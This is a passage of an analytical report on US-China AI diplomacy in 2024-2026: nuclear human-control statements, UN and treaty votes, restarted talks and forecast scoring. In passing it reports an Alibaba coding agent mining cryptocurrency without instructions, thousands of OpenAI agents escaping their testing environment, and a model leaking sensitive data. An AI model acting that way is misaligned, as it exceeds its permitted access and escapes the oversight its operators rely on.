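The presidents met again about six weeks later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the American election. They signed nothing, but each government published a readout, its own account of the meeting, and Beijing published a fuller one the next day. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the first two accounts side by side. The American readout is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and the fuller Chinese account is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

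| Subject | American readout, 16 November | First Chinese readout, 16 November | Second Chinese account, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" for it | The presidents "stressed the need" for it | The presidents "affirmed the need" for it |
| Risks of AI systems in general | A need to "address" them and "improve AI safety" | Not mentioned | A need to "deal with" them and "make AI safer" |
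| AI in the military field | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

On the central point, all three texts contain the phrase "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and differ only in the verb, "affirmed" or "stressed". Two governments' separate accounts of a conversation are unlikely to match this closely unless the governments negotiated the wording beforehand.

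The first Chinese readout is less detailed on everything else. It left out the passage on military AI, which the foreign ministry supplied a day later. Until then, someone reading only the Chinese text could have concluded that Beijing accepted the nuclear sentence but rejected the one on military AI. The added passage even included the word "responsible", which Zhao had said China frequently resisted. Beijing may have omitted the passage deliberately, or the first text may just have been a summary.

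The sentence about nuclear use in the two readouts of 16 November doesn't contain the word "AI", but it appears in a paragraph about AI, so its meaning is fairly plain. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) mentioned AI explicitly, reporting that the presidents wanted "human control, instead of AI" over the decision.

The sentence covers only "the decision to use" the weapons, while the Western pledges also cover "informing and executing" that decision. It therefore leaves out early warning, decision support and the systems that carry out a leader's order. It also doesn't define "control". Neither president said his country would do anything. They affirmed a need, which is weaker than accepting a duty. On the ladder of agreements, the outcome belongs on the second rung, parallel statements, although Sullivan called it an agreement.

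Sullivan was fairly modest about the statement's importance. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said the two countries had made it for the first time, but he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

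### Scoring the claims

The South China Morning Post's report is contradicted, because the meeting ended without the agreement it predicted. The 2024 Lima statement doesn't change this, since it came a year late, doesn't cover drones and is not a ban. Lawfare confirms that Washington went into the summit seeking an agreement on nuclear command, so the report's two sources may have been describing that aim, and the reporters may have mistaken it for a result.

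Lawfare's claim that China "won't yet commit" to keeping decisions on nuclear use with humans was right when made but was overtaken about a year later. It doesn't deserve a harsher verdict, because "yet" left open a later commitment, and the article expected more talks to bring one.

"Overtaken" seems the right verdict, though it does not mean that China has accepted the whole American formula. A defender of Lawfare could ask for a better score, because the claim was about keeping "autonomy" out of "nuclear command and control", and Lima covers only the final decision. China still has not made the commitment that the article literally described. This is a fair point about the wording, but the article treated a promise of human control over nuclear decisions as the American half of the bargain and asked why China would not match it. In Lima, China accepted a good part of that promise.

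Breaking Defense's doubt about a binding restriction is still standing. Neither government has accepted one on AI in nuclear command. Critics of pessimism sometimes cite Lima as proof that the doubters of 2023 were wrong, but a non-binding sentence can't refute a doubt about binding ones. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) made the same distinction within a week of the Lima meeting. It welcomed the statement, noted that it was not binding, and warned that there was "no guarantee" of a formal agreement to follow. (That warning is itself too vague to score, as both outcomes fit it.)

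Joe Wang also deserves some credit for thinking that Washington and Beijing were most likely to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. Their first common language on military decisions was about that subject. But he gave no date, and his argument would have been wrong as a forecast for that week's summit.

### What changed in twelve months?

Nobody outside the two governments can say with much confidence how Beijing's position changed. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan of the Chinese refusal at Seoul and asked about the change. He replied that he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. When another reporter pressed him on the negotiations, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

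The two governments had talked more by the second meeting, and both readouts mention a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI. They had also co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. This fits Lawfare's prediction that an agreement would take more talking, although the sequence alone doesn't show that the talking led to the agreement.

The request may also have narrowed. In November 2023 the reported aims were a ban, or an agreement to keep autonomy out of nuclear command systems entirely. A statement that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons restricts a government much less, because it can keep adding AI to everything around that decision. It isn't clear which side proposed the narrower wording.

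The setting also differed. The Political Declaration and the Seoul blueprint were other governments' projects, whereas in Lima, Xi spoke as Biden's equal. If Zhao was right that China wanted to counterbalance American standard-setting, this equal footing would have made the same idea easier to accept. That is conjecture, and so is any explanation based on the American election. Beijing may have wanted to settle something with Biden before he left, but it had just as good a reason to save its concessions for Trump. Sullivan said he had no assurance that the new administration would carry the statement forward.

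Two of the obstacles Lawfare identified, distrust and the difficulty of verification, appear not to have changed much. The readouts show plenty of distrust over Taiwan, export controls and alleged cyberattacks, and they include no way to check what either country's systems do. The governments agreed anyway, but only to a statement of principle, which needs no inspectors, and both obstacles are soft constraints on a statement of that kind. They would matter far more to a treaty, and the Lima statement is no reason to discount them in that case.

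### Russia and the United Nations

Russia has been harder to persuade than China. The General Assembly's December 2025 list of existing national statements on human control included those of the United States, China, France and Britain, but none from Russia.

That list appears in the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command adopted on 1 December 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. The nonbinding resolution demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate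 decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, in the General Assembly's record. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| Against | United States, Russia, France, United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

The United States, France and Britain, which had made the most far-reaching pledges of their own, voted against the resolution, while China, which had drawn so much doubt in 2023, abstained. According to RSIS, the three objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers, and reports that Pakistan complained that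 the resolution covered only command systems and ignored other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons.

None of this means that the United States had withdrawn its pledge. The Assembly asked for oversight of whole systems, which goes well beyond the Lima sentence, and for governments to publish doctrines they prefer to keep secret. The Trump administration also voted against milder texts, including a general resolution on military AI on the same day. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, and this one passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. The administration told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the general text risked leading towards "a global governance regime". A forecaster who knew only that Washington favoured human control would have got both votes wrong.

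### The 2026 treaty review

The next test came at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Under this 1968 treaty, most countries renounced nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The conference made decisions by consensus, so the other governments could not outvote those that resisted.

Proposals for human control over nuclear command had "unusually broad support" at first, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reported that the first draft of the final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and that several governments asked for an explicit mention of decisions on use. A 13 May revision added a reference to the risks of AI, a change that the Arms Control Association's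 *Into the Final Week* attributes to pressure from states that wanted stronger wording. The next version included the phrase "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control".

The president of the conference then removed the wording to find a text that everyone could accept. According to Elbahtimy in *One Day To Go*, the third revision kept only a generic phrase about discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command, and that the final draft had none of it.

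That account suggests that the other four recognised nuclear powers could have accepted some sentence on human control, even though three of them had voted against the UN resolution five months earlier. Russia was not to blame for everything, though. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that all five worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the document. The joint statement that Dean had hoped for in 2024 was no closer either. The five had met in Casablanca before the conference, and Liang and Flatoff (2026), in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, report that diplomatic sources thought they were unlikely to issue a joint statement in New York on any subject.

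Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, in the middle of the conference. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization", but added, "I don't want to say anybody committed." The conference ended eight days later, the third in a row without an agreed document. The main dispute was between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme, so a sentence on AI would have failed with the rest of the text even if Russia had accepted it.

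## Could the United States and China hold official talks on AI?

Official talks are the most modest form of agreement. The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed to do when they met at Woodside. No second round followed for more than two years. In 2026, under an American president who rejected global rules for AI, the two governments agreed to restart the talks, discussed AI in New York and announced a new dialogue.

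### What went wrong in Geneva

According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips. The United States refused to lift the controls in exchange for promises about safety.

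Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' July 2026 podcast *From Geneva*. He blamed poor preparation, because the governments had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. The two presidents' readouts in Lima had described the meeting more favourably.

Seth Center, the former State Department official who led the American team, blamed China's "scripted" diplomacy, which he said did not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI, according to a commentator's article carried by the Hindustan Times. Other American veterans of the talks said it was hard to ensure that Chinese participants had the authority to negotiate. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so the Americans also struggled to work out whom to negotiate with.

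Those are American accounts, and Beijing had its own reasons to be wary. According to the commentary, China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, and worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for keeping it behind. According to an essay in China-US Focus, formal cooperation on sensitive technology often seems to China to carry more risk than benefit while distrust is so deep.

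All these obstacles are soft constraints, because governments can settle an agenda in advance, send people with authority and stop asking for chips. They had about eight months to do so before Biden left office, but did not. The next administration was openly hostile to international AI governance, which gave observers another reason to expect no progress.

### Who said the talks could not resume?

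Thorbecke described a "prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing was impossible, which suggests that many people had ruled out new talks. But it is hard to find a named person who said, between Geneva and the spring of 2026, that official talks could not resume under Trump.

Singer's title includes the words "previously impossible". He meant that in 2024 the two sides could not have had a conversation in which both accepted that the most extreme risks were real, and he made the point to argue that this obstacle had gone. But he called scepticism about official dialogue "appropriate", and he thought a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition was unrealistic. That last claim has no deadline and has not been proved wrong.

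Other writers argued for talks without predicting them, so their claims can't be scored for accuracy. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, November 2025) described Trump as "aggressively dismissing" global governance of AI but also said that neither country could fully address the risks alone. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, January 2026), by Biden's former national security adviser, said it was too risky for either side to race ahead without engaging the other.

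Center came closest to claiming that the talks were pointless when he complained that scripted talks were unlikely to achieve much. The resumption of talks does not refute him, because Chinese officials could easily stick to scripted remarks in the next round.

Unofficial talks continued throughout the gap. Chinese and Western groups had held about a dozen since 2023, according to Thorbecke, and Brookings and Tsinghua University had been running one on AI and national security for seven years. David Edelman, who takes part in it, said on the Brookings podcast that such meetings are a safe place to explore ideas because governments can deny any connection to the results. American officials were more suspicious and alleged that China sent spies.

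Hass said progress in these unofficial talks had been "jagged": several meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then there was a sudden improvement. He thought official talks might follow the same pattern. If so, two years of silence after Geneva was weaker evidence against a second round than it seemed at the time.

### The agreement to restart

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Before the summit, American Treasury officials said publicly that the presidents would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, had just returned from China, where they had discussed the risk of people losing control of AI systems. They wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they had found a basis for a structured dialogue.

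Singer recommended starting with how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare methods of "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would not share the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

The presidents agreed to restart the official dialogue, but it was not clear what it would cover. When reporters asked which guardrails they had discussed, Trump said the ones "that we talk about all the time". Asked whether the risks were biological, nuclear or cyber, he said, "Could be, yeah." The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) concluded that the governments had not yet defined a common problem. It suggested that the vagueness might suit both governments, because a dialogue keeps their options open without restricting competition.

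Hass took the announcement more seriously. He reasoned that the presidents knew they would meet again in Washington in September and would not have raised expectations unless they intended "some semblance of progress" by then. His forecast of progress by September proved correct.

For a while, official talks on AI looked uncertain. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, which would be the first official one under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026). The Center for American Progress (2026), which expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side, mentioned a later report denying that the talks would happen. American officials had wanted at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's visit, but after many delays they had to fit the subject into a pre-summit trade negotiation.

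Relations over AI were also getting worse. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors. This practice, called distillation, uses one model's answers to train another. China's commerce ministry defended it as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies. On 13 September China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using AI-generated content to spread political rumours.

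### New York and Washington

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was mostly about trade and had one sentence on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

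This short exchange probably ended the two-year gap. Officials acting for both governments discussed AI, and both governments said so, which is all the first rung requires. In later statements, the governments also called the November meeting the "next" one, which suggests they were counting an earlier exchange, presumably this one.

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, and the governments published their accounts after the visit. The accounts of the New York, Washington and Shenzhen meetings compare as follows.

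| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" | The teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington: the dialogue | The countries "established" it and will meet next "by November 2026" | They "agreed to establish" it, with the next round "in November" |
| Washington: the incident channel | They agreed to establish one | They agreed to establish one |
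| Washington: what to call AI | They agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | They agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | The foreign ministry's readout mentions no specific safety mechanism |

The American and Chinese accounts from Washington match on substance, but in the American account the dialogue already existed, while in the Chinese one it was still to be set up. The disagreement over terminology is odder. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House presented "super intelligence" as a term both presidents had agreed to use. Xinhua, however, kept to "AI". This disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows that the American government can describe something as agreed when the Chinese side does not act on it.

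Critics thought the result had little substance. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that the channel might amount to Bessent and He phoning each other in a crisis. Prescott also cited a report that a more formal version lacked both Trump's approval and China's explicit consent. By the time he published, on 30 September, Xinhua had announced that China had agreed to a channel, so any remaining doubt was about what form it would take.

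But Bessent soon gave the critics some support. In an interview published on 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the channel, he told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process to China and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He would hardly have needed to propose something the two countries had already worked out. In September they had agreed to create a channel but had not yet designed it.

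### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

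That meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
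- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first of these commitments would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a general could satisfy the third by ordering an offensive and leaving machines to carry it out. Even the third goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of them. The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's own account, and the Chinese readout mentions no specific safety mechanism. Bessent may still be right, since Beijing's first readout from Lima was also incomplete. Until China publishes a similar account, his statement is one government's description of a conversation and does not reach the second rung, which requires parallel statements.

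It is also unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's "next exchange" as the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the governments kept their promise, provided the presidents discussed AI, as Bessent says they did. But according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese statement provided for an AI-specific dialogue in November, and an hour-long meeting between the presidents with trade on the agenda does not fit that description well.

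The September summit also launched a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs, whose progress is much easier to follow. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's commerce ministry had announced the board's first meeting, held by video on 13 November. Without a similar notice about the AI dialogue that gives a date and lists who attended, we can't tell whether the governments kept their promise.

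### Scoring the September forecasts

September 2026 is a good test of forecasters because several published within two weeks of the same summit. The table applies the report's five verdicts to their claims about AI.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thorbecke, 10 September: there is a "narrow opening" for safety talks, perhaps this month | Officials discussed AI on 20 September | Held to its deadline |
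| Sam Altman, 12 September: a US-China deal is not hard | No shared standards or testing yet | Still standing |
| Atlantic Council, 14 September: don't count on the presidents to slow AI, but don't count them out | A dialogue, and no slowdown | Too vague to score |
| Hindustan Times, 20 September: distrust "will scupper" co-operation | A dialogue and an agreed channel | Too vague to score |
| Jiang Tianjiao, 20 September: a joint AI working group is unlikely | Neither government announced one | Held to its deadline |
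| Jiang Tianjiao, 20 September: concrete bilateral steps are unlikely | The governments agreed to set up a channel | Contradicted, with a small penalty |
| Kevin Allison, 21 September: at best a working group, hotline or framework for talks | A hotline and a framework for talks | Held to its deadline |
| Center for American Progress, before the summit: no AI treaty in September | No treaty | Held to its deadline |

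Allison made the best forecast, although it is hard to tell from his section's heading, "There's no realistic path to an AI agreement". He was one of several fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American research institute, who contributed to Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*. He listed three outcomes as the most that the summit could produce, and two of them happened. He also expected no signed agreement that would make a meaningful breakthrough, and there was none. He reasoned that the two governments define risk differently, with Beijing caring most about protecting the Communist Party.

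He had some help, because the article came out the day after Bessent publicly proposed a notification mechanism, which made a hotline an obvious candidate. But nobody outside the talks knew whether Beijing would accept one.

Allison's colleague Elly Rostoum saw "little appetite" on either side for working together on cybersecurity. Bessent later said his talks with He had covered cyberattacks by non-state actors, but discussing a threat is not the same as cooperating against it, so her doubt still stands. Another colleague, Emily Otto, thought the common ground lay in the problem of controlling AI. Bessent's statement that the same talks covered uncontrolled AI agents is some evidence for her view.

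The commentary in the Hindustan Times had good evidence for its pessimism. (Its original publisher is unconfirmed, though the style resembles The Economist's.) The quarrel over distillation, Chen's essay, the scripted diplomacy and the confusion of Chinese agencies were all real, and the summit resolved none of them. The two governments could still reach an agreement because promising another meeting requires very little trust.

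The two governments did issue parallel statements, as the commentator had said they might, but without the suggested content. Neither Xinhua's text nor the White House passage on AI that The Korea Times quotes repeats the nuclear consensus or names dangers such as bioterrorism. The governments did, however, do more to set up further contact than the commentator had thought possible.

Jiang's doubt about a working group looks more accurate on close inspection. Trump and Xi could create such bodies, since their Board of Trade launched one on access to agricultural markets, but they did not create one for AI. Jiang was also less wrong about concrete bilateral steps than it first appeared, because Bessent said in October that he still had to propose the notification process.

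Thorbecke was right about the opening, but it did not come about the way she wanted. She wanted the governments to keep AI safety separate from the rest of their economic contest, because Chinese state media had warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain China. Instead, trade negotiators handled AI during their talks. They did leave chips out, as she had advised. Her larger hope was that each side would learn what the other fears and what it is doing about those fears. She set no deadline for this, and the dialogue has barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether it will happen.

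Optimistic claims need the same scrutiny. After the New York talks, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism was an "initial outcome", but it was still an American proposal that Beijing had not accepted. He turned out to be roughly right five days later, when both governments announced a channel.

Altman gave a better idea of what he meant by a "one-page document" in the same interview (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*), when he said it would be wonderful if the two countries agreed on "some shared standards and testing". The September statements contain no standards. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would be a start, but the two countries would still need to agree on shared methods.

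### Why did the talks resume?

People close to the talks explain the change in different ways, and the order of events helps to sort the explanations.

One explanation is that AI had begun to frighten officials in both countries. By May, according to Singer, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that criminals or other attackers might use AI against American banks. That would help explain why a treasury secretary took charge of AI diplomacy. In China, Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and in March 2026 the government warned of data leaks from a popular AI agent and banned state workers from using it.

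Chinese experts were also taking extreme risks more seriously. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and that an Anthropic co-founder considered the results similar to his company's. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. In Geneva, the Americans had wanted to discuss risks that their counterparts had not come to discuss, but two years later they were more likely to find someone in Beijing who shared their concern.

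The most dramatic incidents came too late to explain why the talks restarted. In September, after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment, a Chinese regulator warned of "extreme loss of control", but the presidents had agreed to resume talks four months earlier. The incidents may still have made an alert channel more attractive, which would fit Jiang's remark that further progress "might also need some accident or crisis".

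It is also doubtful that Trump himself was alarmed. Two days before Xi's visit to the White House, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and compared worries about its safety to a hoax. After the meetings he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Any fear of AI that drove American policy was probably Bessent's.

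Stronger Chinese models may have removed another obstacle, Beijing's insistence on linking AI talks to chip supplies. An adviser to China's government told the commentator in the Hindustan Times that Beijing might no longer feel the need to make that link, because Chinese laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April. The absence of chips from the New York agenda supports this. So does Xi's meeting with Trump on 19 November, which went ahead three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

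The evidence is thin, though. The adviser is anonymous and said only that Beijing "may" feel this way. By the commentary's estimate, China still had only about one-seventh of America's computing power, so it had good reason to keep asking for chips.

Bessent draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same models. He thinks their power worried Beijing because anyone can download and adapt them. He pointed to an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators instead say Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. Each account makes the side giving it look good, and none is easy to check.

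Better Chinese models also made cooperation harder in some ways. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says the release of Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley and intensified the argument about distillation. Bessent, who was supposed to lead the talks, then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

The remaining explanation is that the presidents wanted better relations in general, mainly because of trade, and the AI talks were a result of that. This fits the events of September best. If concern about AI had been the main reason, the governments would probably have managed to hold the dedicated AI round that American officials wanted. That round kept being delayed, while the trade talks went ahead and included AI. The two lead negotiators, Bessent and He, were in charge of trade. Warm relations between the leaders also survived quarrels that might have ended a separate AI dialogue,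 including the accusations about distillation.

But a trade thaw does not explain why the presidents chose to talk about AI, when their statements could have covered only issues like coal, soybeans and fentanyl. Edelman found it remarkable that any technology was among the top five issues for an American and a Chinese president, and he saw this as continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations.

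The most likely account combines these explanations. The thaw determined when the governments talked, and worry about cyberattacks and uncontrolled systems helped put AI on the agenda. China's greater confidence may have helped it stop insisting on chips, but the evidence for this is the weakest. The talks have restarted only once, so nobody can say whether they would have resumed if any one of these causes had been missing.

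### What is still pending

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

China has not clearly endorsed Bessent's account of the agreement on military decisions, the November round still needs confirmation, and the governments have not published how the incident channel will work. A Chinese readout from Miami that mentioned human involvement in military decisions would move Bessent's claim up to the second rung.

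Trade may take up most of the meeting. The presidents still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If the thaw made the AI talks possible, failure to extend the truce would put those talks at risk too.

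## Has a binding treaty on AI proved impossible?

The agreements between the United States and China on AI are not legally binding, and neither are the joint declarations. Governments have sought binding treaties in two other forums. At the Council of Europe, they agreed on a treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. At United Nations talks in Geneva, they have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026, they again failed to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons.

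### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. When Albania signed it in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) described the convention as the first binding international treaty to make the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

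Parties must have laws or other measures that hold AI systems to principles including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough about it to challenge the result. Governments must also assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though the convention itself bans none. Each government decides how strict its measures should be, depending on how severe and how likely the harm is, and reports on them to a conference of the parties. No international inspectors check the reports, so the treaty does not reach the fifth rung.

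The obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. The EU made a declaration on private companies when it ratified, and Ukraine had already chosen "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

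The exemptions for security are broader. The treaty does not apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The treaty fully covers a welfare office's use of AI to detect fraud, but it does not cover an armed drone or, in most cases, an unreleased frontier model.

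### Is the convention in force?

Ten parties signed in Vilnius on the first day, 5 September 2024. Eunews (2024) lists them as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, on the last day of the Paris summit. Albania's signature brought the total to 21.

Signing the convention only shows an intention to ratify it. According to an earlier notice from the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced, after the European Parliament had approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*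 (2026)). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three required from member states.

The convention was probably still not in force in early December 2026. After a June update, the Dutch Treaty Database listed no date for its entry into force for the EU. The convention needed a fifth ratification by the end of August to be in force by 1 December, and governments had been slow to ratify until then.

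The delay also limits who can join, because countries that took no part in drafting the convention, including China, cannot become parties until it is in force.

### Which claims does the convention contradict?

The convention contradicts the broadest sceptical claim, that governments cannot agree on any binding treaty about AI. States have signed it, and one large party has ratified it. But it is hard to find a named person who made so broad a claim before September 2024, so the error can't be counted against anyone. A narrower claim, that no AI treaty would bind anyone by the end of 2026, would probably be right.

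Most of the sceptical claims in the earlier sections are narrower, and the convention has little bearing on them. It doesn't resolve doubts about a binding restriction between the United States and China, because China has not joined and military uses are exempt. It also doesn't affect Trump's promise to block "globalist regulation". The Biden administration signed the convention, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and seems unlikely to ratify it.

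The best evidence on whether the exemptions made the agreement possible comes from governments that faced both a treaty that excluded defence and proposals about weapons. Israel signed the convention in September 2024. Three months later it abstained on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons, even though the resolution was not binding, and the following year it voted against another. Britain also signed the convention, but in October 2026 it did not back a call for binding negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States shows the same pattern, though its government changed in between. These countries were willing to accept legal obligations on AI as long as their armed forces were exempt.

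This doesn't prove that they would have refused a convention that covered defence, since nobody offered them one. The treaty was also relatively easy to agree for other reasons. The EU's own AI Act had come into force a month before the signing, so the EU was mostly promising other countries what it had already required of itself. Council of Europe members also had decades of experience with shared human rights law. And because the treaty needs only five ratifications to take effect, no single country could stop the others from going ahead.

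The defence exemption is the most convincing of these explanations for Israel and the United States, which are neither bound by the AI Act nor members of the Council of Europe. For the EU, its own legislation may explain more. Letting signatories choose how to treat private companies probably helped too, since Ukraine used that option as soon as it signed.

### Two objections to banning autonomous weapons

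In July 2015, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Within days, the journalist Evan Ackerman argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that no letter, UN declaration or ratified ban would keep people from building armed autonomous robots, because the technology was too easy to get and too useful for other purposes. He thought it better to make such robots behave ethically, and suggested that they might one day cause fewer casualties than human soldiers.

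Ackerman argues that a ban would not work. In 2012, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman raised a different objection, that the countries that matter would never agree to one. They wrote that limits on autonomous weapons would probably be popular with states that do little fighting, but would have little influence on the states whose practice matters most.

A signed treaty would be strong evidence against Anderson and Waxman's claim, at least if major military powers joined it. It would not be evidence against Ackerman's, because governments and armed groups might keep building the weapons anyway. The failure to agree on a treaty doesn't support Ackerman's claim either, which still stands mainly because nobody has been able to test it. Armed forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks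 on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), but this doesn't test his claim because no ban was in place.

His claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak one, that some people would break a ban, is surely right, but people break every law. The strong one, that a ban would make no real difference to how many such weapons exist or who has them, is much more interesting and needs evidence about how governments behave under similar bans.

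### How one country can block a treaty

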